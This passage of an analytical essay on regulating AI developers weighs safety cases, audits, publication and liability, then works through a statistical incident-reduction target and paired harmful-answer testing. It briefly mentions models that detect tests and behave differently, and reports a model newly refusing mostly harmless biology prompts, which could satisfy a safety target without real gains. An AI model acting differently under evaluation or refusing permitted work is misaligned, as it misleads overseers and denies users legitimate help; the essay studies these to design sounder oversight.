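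A safety case needs a sceptical reader because the developer who writes it wants it to succeed. An independent auditor can be that reader, but the audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. An audit of whether the company followed its own procedures would miss inadequate procedures. Auditing the safety case itself would mean testing the evidence and looking for missing risks, which takes more access and expertise. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator may even have to produce its own risk estimates, and Raman and colleagues say governments will have to build the capacity to evaluate companies' claims.

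Even a good auditor may struggle to assess a general-purpose model. Raman and colleagues concede that it isn't easy to make a safety case covering many capabilities, their interactions and behaviour that appears only in particular settings. A model that detects tests and behaves differently in them would also mislead an auditor who relied on those tests. The developer faces pressure to improve mostly when it needs approval for a more capable model, because an argument that was good enough for the old one may no longer hold. Between releases it has little reason to do more, unless the regulator requires it to revise the case after incidents.

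### Publication without a target

A government can also require developers to publish safety information and leave customers, journalists and investors to react. This needs less judgement from the regulator than any of the alternatives above, since the regulator only has to define the information and check that it is accurate. METR could compare the twelve company frameworks, and other researchers could grade them, because the companies had put them online. But publication was voluntary, and by December 2025 only twelve of the twenty companies that had joined the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included publishing a framework, had published one.

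If developers publish incident rates, luck will affect the top and bottom of any ranking most, as it did with North Carolina's schools. The regulator can reduce this effect by publishing several years of data with confidence intervals, and by grouping developers it can't reliably tell apart instead of ranking them. Publicity can also discourage honest reporting, as the complaints about California's disengagement figures suggest, and this is the more serious objection. Coglianese and Crum point to American aviation, which has an anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour or impairment in pilots. An anonymous channel would give an AI regulator information that companies might otherwise suppress, but it wouldn't produce a reliable count.

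### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused. In principle, this gives it a constant incentive to improve without a baseline or target. If each incident costs a developer $1 million in damages, a fix that prevents two incidents a year saves it $2 million a year on average. Chance affects what the developer pays in a given year but averages out over time, and there is no ratchet, because a good year doesn't make the next one more expensive. The regulator needs very little information, since injured people and their lawyers have to collect the evidence.

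Injured people often can't win compensation, because a claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the product, and sometimes more than that. Coglianese and Crum describe a London coroner's finding that social media contributed to a 14-year-old girl's suicide, but note how hard it is to establish the precise cause in an individual case. If only a quarter of injured people win compensation, the fix in the example saves the developer $500,000 instead of $2 million, and may not be worth installing. Claims against the developer are even less likely to succeed when the harm is spread thinly over many people or caused by criminals using a model.

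The main objection for frontier AI is that liability comes after the harm and can't exceed what the company can pay. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, the scale in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, would bankrupt almost any developer. A company facing a small chance of such a disaster therefore has less reason to prevent it than society does. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards, but insurers would find the risk as hard to estimate as regulators do.

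### Comparing and combining the alternatives

| Alternative | Effect of chance | What the regulator needs | Pressure to improve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum level | Small, except near the limit; useless counts for catastrophes | A justified limit, plus incident rates or risk estimates | None below the limit, unless ALARP applies | The limit may be too loose |
| Control chart | Few false alarms, but slow to detect small changes | A run of comparable results | None while results are stable | A stable but poor record triggers no inquiry |
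| Best-product standard | Large if the best observed count sets the standard | Comparable results for similar products | Strong, especially for laggards | The safest product may be the least useful |
| Process duty | Little | Internal records and skilled inspectors | Some, if the company takes the process seriously | A company can comply on paper |
| Safety case with audit | Only through the test evidence | Expert reviewers with deep access | Mainly when a new model needs approval | The developer writes the argument, and tests may miss dangers |
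| Publication | Makes rankings unreliable | Common definitions and checks for accuracy | Depends on customers, investors and the press | Publicity may discourage reporting |
| Liability | Averages out over time | Very little | Strong where claims succeed | Comes too late and can't cover a catastrophe |

A maximum level and a control chart work well together because each covers the other's main weakness. Suppose the maximum is 30 incidents a month. A developer that averages 60 could satisfy its control chart but would exceed the maximum. A developer that averages 5 would have an upper control limit of about 12, so a jump to 15 would trigger an inquiry despite being well below the maximum. Neither rule requires a stable developer with 5 incidents to improve, but that may be acceptable if the maximum is strict enough.

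For developers in between, the regulator could borrow from both ALARP and Top Runner. If one developer halves its harmful answers with an affordable filter, that is good evidence that the filter is reasonably practicable. The regulator could then ask the others to adopt something similar or explain why they can't. This would spread improvements without ranking developers by noisy figures. The regulator could also check whether a developer uses a safeguard much more easily than whether its underlying rate of harmful answers has fallen by 10%. But developers might hide effective safeguards from rivals, so the regulator would have to learn about them through its own inspections.

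Process duties and outcome figures also correct each other. An audit can show whether a company that reports few incidents is actually looking for them, and an auditor can use an unexplained rise on a control chart to decide which part of a safety plan to examine first. For dangers too rare to appear in any count, the regulator would have to rely mainly on safety cases and capability thresholds, with the power to stop a release if the evidence is inadequate. Liability could cover the ordinary harms that the regulator has missed, provided that injured people can obtain the company's records.

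## A target rule for AI developers, worked through

The rule below is illustrative, and its settings, including the 10% cut, are assumptions chosen to show how the parts work together. The example developer has 10 million uses a year and counted 60 incidents over three baseline years, or 2.0 per million uses.

### The rule in eight steps

1. The regulator counts incidents under one broad definition that doesn't change during the programme. It treats incidents with a common cause, such as one published jailbreak, as a single event, because the statistical test assumes that events are independent. If incidents came in batches of four and the regulator counted each one, a developer that met the target would fail about 18% of the time instead of 4%.
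2. It divides the count by completed tasks, which are harder to inflate than model calls.
3. The baseline is the total count for three years divided by the total number of tasks. One year depends too much on luck, and a much longer period would describe models that nobody uses any more.
4. The rate must be 10% below the baseline in the first year, 19% below in the second, and then 27%, 34% and 41%. A developer that cuts its rate by a tenth every year will exactly meet this schedule.
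5. A developer fails only if its count is so high that a developer that had made the required cut would reach it less than 5% of the time. This tolerance band depends on the amount of data, unlike the flat 20% band for European railways.
6. Developers with fewer than 10 million tasks a year are exempt. With only five incidents a year, the test would miss a doubling of the underlying rate about half the time. The exemption depends on use, so a developer can't gain or lose it by luck.
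7. The first failure leads to an inquiry, and only a second failure in a row leads to a penalty. The inquiry can find out whether the developer changed how it counts incidents or whether its customers moved to a riskier product.
8. The regulator publishes all five limits at the start and doesn't tighten them early. The next baseline will pool all five years, which weakens the ratchet effect because delaying a fix until the last year gains little.

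### The exact test

*Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) credits the test in step 5 to Przyborowski and Wilenski, who published it in 1940. Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, gives a version that allows for different amounts of exposure, along with free software that calculates it.

Let X be the baseline count, Y the new count, and E0 and E1 the exposure in each period. If the developer has made exactly the required cut, each incident in the combined total has the same probability of falling in the new year:

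p = 0.9 × E1 / (0.9 × E1 + E0).

With constant use, the baseline has three times the exposure of the new year, so p = 0.9/3.9, or about 0.231. The probability of a count of y or more, given a total of t = 60 + y, is then a binomial sum:

P(Y ≥ y) = Σ C(t, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(t − k), for k from y to t.

For 27 new incidents out of 87, this gives 5.5%, which is just above the 5% threshold, so the developer does not fail. For 28 out of 88, it gives 3.8%, so the developer fails if it reports 28 or more new incidents.

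This limit is generous, because the target is 18 incidents but the developer could report 27, which is 35% more than the baseline average of 20, and still pass. If use doubled to 20 million tasks, p would be 0.375 and the developer would fail at 51 incidents, or 2.55 per million. The band narrows slightly because there is more data from the new year.

The regulator has to specify the exact form of the test in advance, because a developer facing a penalty would otherwise argue for whichever version cleared it. In Fay's example, two standard ways of calculating a two-sided test give probabilities of 0.050 and 0.033 for the same data.

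### How often the rule is wrong

The cut-off depends on the baseline, which is also subject to chance. A developer with an underlying rate of 2.0 per million might count 50 incidents in the baseline years, which would put the cut-off at 24, or 70, which would put it at 31. To find the true error rate, the regulator must average over all the baseline counts the developer could have had:

P(fail) = Σ P(X = x) × P(Y ≥ c(x)),

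where c(x) is the cut-off for a baseline of x. The table gives the result for the first year, compared with the same rule without a band and with a cut-off one incident lower.

| Real change in the underlying rate | Fails with no band | Fails with the exact 5% band (28 after a baseline of 60) | Fails with a cut-off one lower (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10%, as required | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| No change | 65% | 9% | 12% |
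| Rises by half | 98% | 67% | 73% |
| Doubles | over 99% | 97% | 98% |

The exact test has an error rate below 5% because counts are whole numbers, so the regulator has to round the cut-off up. A simpler calculation that treated the baseline as exactly right would give failure rates of 1.7% for the developer that met the target and 5.2% for the one that didn't change. Those figures are too low because they ignore the chance of a lucky baseline, which is one of the main causes of failure.

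### False failures and false passes

The band removes most of the false failures, but it also raises the pass rate for a developer that made no progress from 35% to 91%. The difference in failure rates between that developer and one that improved by 10% shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5.

The band does make a failure better evidence that a developer didn't improve. Suppose half of all developers make the required cut and the other half make no change. The share of failing developers that made no change is 57% without the band and about 70% with it. But a pass becomes almost meaningless, because only 51% of the developers that pass with the band made the cut, compared with 50% of all developers.

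In its first year, the rule mainly guards against serious deterioration. A regulator that wanted it to do more could use a looser test for opening an inquiry, which burdens a developer far less than a penalty. At a 20% significance level, the developer would fail with 23 or more incidents. A developer that had met the target would face an unnecessary inquiry about 17% of the time, and one that hadn't changed would face an inquiry 29% of the time.

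The rule becomes stricter each year for a developer whose rate never changes, because the limits keep falling from the same baseline. Its chance of failing is roughly 9% in the first year, 29% in the third and 56% in the fifth. A developer that keeps to the schedule has about a 4% chance of failing each year, so its chance of at least one inquiry in five years is below 20%. An annually reset target wouldn't become stricter in this way, because missed improvement wouldn't carry over to the next year.

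Requiring two failures in a row makes mistaken penalties very rare. In the first two years, the chance of a penalty would be about 0.4% for a developer on schedule, 3% for an unchanged developer, and 96% for one whose rate doubled and stayed there. Both results are compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky baseline can cause both failures, which makes these percentages higher than they would be if the failures were independent. Requiring a second failure delays the penalty for a real doubling by a year, but the inquiry should start after the first failure.

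### Ten times as many incidents

If the baseline were 600 incidents instead of 60, the first-year target would be 180 and the developer would fail at 207. The band would then extend 15% above the target instead of 56%.

| Real change in the underlying rate | Fails with 60 baseline incidents | Fails with 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10%, as required | 4% | 5% |
| No change | 9% | 34% |
| Rises by 10% | 17% | 79% |
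| Rises by half | 67% | nearly 100% |

Even then, two-thirds of developers that had not improved would pass. To fail 80% of them in the first year, the regulator would need over 2,200 baseline incidents, or about 750 a year. The easiest way to get more data is to count less serious events.

Waymo's crash data show how much difference this makes. In 271.3 million miles, its cars had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, but only about 3 with a serious injury or worse. At that rate, a baseline of 60 serious crashes would take about 5.4 billion miles. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The company usually combines crashes from all its software versions, because separating them would make its comparisons less precise. An AI regulator would have to combine incidents from successive models for the same reason, and would then be judging the developer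 more than any one model.

Tracking minor events helps only if they rise and fall with serious ones. Among Waymo's five areas, Los Angeles had the highest rate of injury crashes, at 0.86 per million miles, but no serious ones. With only three serious crashes in all, that could easily be chance, and the data can't show whether the injury-crash rate is a good substitute for the serious-crash rate.

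The oil industry has tried to build such metrics. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a federal investigator asked the industry to develop common safety indicators. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* reviews the resulting four tiers of indicators. It found that events in the two most serious tiers were probably too few to judge individual sites, or even many or most companies. The lower tiers had no common definitions, so nobody could use them to compare companies. The indicators also left out some leaks that safety systems had contained, although these might predict worse ones.

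The board wanted stronger protection for employees who report near misses. That protection matters even more if the reports can lead to a fine, because an employee who records an AI agent's near miss would be adding to the count that determines the penalty. A regulator could therefore let near misses trigger an inquiry but base penalties only on events that outsiders can also observe.

### The same rule for a test score

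Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 3% of test prompts and the new one must reduce that by 10%. The regulator runs both models on the same prompts, at the same time and with the same grader. If H0 and H1 are the numbers of harmful answers from the old and new models, the new model fails when

H1 − 0.9 × H0 > 1.645 × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the left-hand side for a model that has made exactly the required cut. Using the same prompts makes s smaller when the two models' results are correlated. If v0 and v1 are the variances of the two counts and ρ is the correlation between the models' results on each prompt, Miller's formula for paired results becomes

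s² = v1 + 0.81 × v0 − 1.8 × ρ × √(v0 × v1).

The table assumes a correlation of 0.5, independent prompts, one answer to each and a perfect grader.

| Test | Fails after the required 10% cut | Fails with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, different for each model | 5% | 16% |
| 2,000 prompts, the same for both | 5% | 22% |
| 20,000 prompts, different for each model | 5% | 60% |
| 20,000 prompts, the same for both | 5% | 84% |

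With 20,000 shared prompts, the rule passes nearly every model that achieves the required improvement and fails most that don't. The regulator can enlarge this sample by paying for more prompts, but it has no such control over the number of incidents.

The regulator can also run each prompt several times. In an example by Miller, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a single model's score. The gain may be larger in paired comparisons, because Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to these comparisons than the choice of questions does. The regulator shouldn't lower the temperature to remove this noise. Miller warns that doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. It would also mean testing settings that customers don't use.

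### Requirements for a fair rerun

Pairing works well when the change is large. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Claude Opus on 141 identical prompts about biological research. The newest version, 4.7, refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had answered, and answered none that its predecessor had refused. If the tendency to refuse had not changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and all 23 switches would be towards refusal about once in 8 million tests.

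The same result shows how a developer can meet a target without making its model safer. Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were harmless and the other two were borderline. The model had already refused all the potentially dangerous requests, and its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The rule therefore needs a second test, using harmless prompts, in which refusals may not rise by more than chance would explain.

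Keeping the same grader is essential. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), changing the grader raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. The measured effect of translating part of the prompts changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change is entirely of a kind the grader misses.

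The grader's false flags cancel in the difference between the two models' failure counts, but not in the percentage change. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in the 20,000-prompt test. That adds about 195 to each model's count, so the old model appears to have about 795 failures. The target becomes 715, and with the tolerance band the new model fails above about 757. If the new model had really cut its harmful answers from 600 to 540, it would appear to have about 735, which misses the target and uses up nearly half of the band before any chance variation. If the correlation is still 0.5, it would fail about 20% of the time instead of 5%. The regulator can estimate the grader's error rates from a human-labelled sample and adjust for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a way to do this when testing a model against a fixed maximum failure rate, including a correction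 for uncertainty about the grader.

Adding prompts can give false confidence if the confidence intervals ignore grader error. Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error due to the grader did not shrink. A regulator should also run the old model against itself, as Kaplan does with two samples from one model. If that comparison shows a change larger than chance would explain, the test shouldn't yet be used to judge any developer.

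A rerun should cover the settings that customers can change. Kaplan took a 9-billion-parameter model that can reason before it answers, trained it on medical advice, and varied the share of that advice that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. This was only one small model, and larger ones may differ, but testing both settings is a small burden compared with missing such a change. Kaplan's method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, but a 10% cut from 3% is a shift of only 0.3 points. Even on capability tests with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026).

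Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) came close to testing this rule in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They gave the same 726 hostile prompts to models from four developers and later to those models' successors, and people rated the answers. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Developer | Older model, text / with images | Newer model, text / with images |
|---|---|---|
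| Anthropic | under 3% / under 3% | about 19–20% on both |
| OpenAI | 4% / 7% | 26% / 27% |
| Alibaba | 32% / 36% | 34% / 35% |
| Mistral | 63% / 72% | 60% / 50% |

On these figures, Anthropic would fail an improvement target badly, and Mistral could pass even though its newer model gave harmful answers at least two and a half times as often as Anthropic's. But the comparison isn't reliable enough to justify a penalty. Seventeen people rated the first set of answers and twelve rated the second, and part of the change may come from stricter raters. A regulator could avoid this by having one group rate old and new answers together, without knowing which model wrote them. The summary changes that Ford and colleagues report, such as a rise of 8 points for OpenAI, also don't match the rates in the table.

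### Where the rule should not apply

The rule is unsuitable for a new kind of product because it has no baseline, and borrowing one from an older product would reward or punish the developer for the differences between the two products. It is also unsuitable when the definition of an incident has changed during the baseline period, or when better monitoring has raised the share of incidents reported, unless the regulator can recalculate the earlier years. If models have begun to recognise the test, pairing the results won't help. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results but couldn't rule it out.

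A target of cutting incidents by 10% a year is most clearly unsuitable for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing one. The baseline count will probably be zero, so no later count can be lower. If the chance rose tenfold, to 10%, there would still be a 90% chance of a year without a catastrophe. At 1% a year, it would take about 220,000 years to collect the 2,200 baseline events needed to detect a missed 10% cut. Even if the cut could be measured, going from 1% to 0.9% would hardly be an acceptable goal for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

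A regulator also can't safely use common minor incidents as a substitute. According to a panel whose findings CBS News reported, BP had greatly reduced its rate of personal injuries before the Texas City explosion and took this as a sign that its refineries were also safe from major accidents. The panel found that relying on injury rates had created false confidence, according to a summary by the Department of Energy (2007). Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so fewer of one needn't mean fewer of the other. Similarly, a developer could halve the number of wrong medical answers its chatbot gives without making it any harder for someone to get help with a biological weapon. That danger calls for safety cases and capability thresholds instead.
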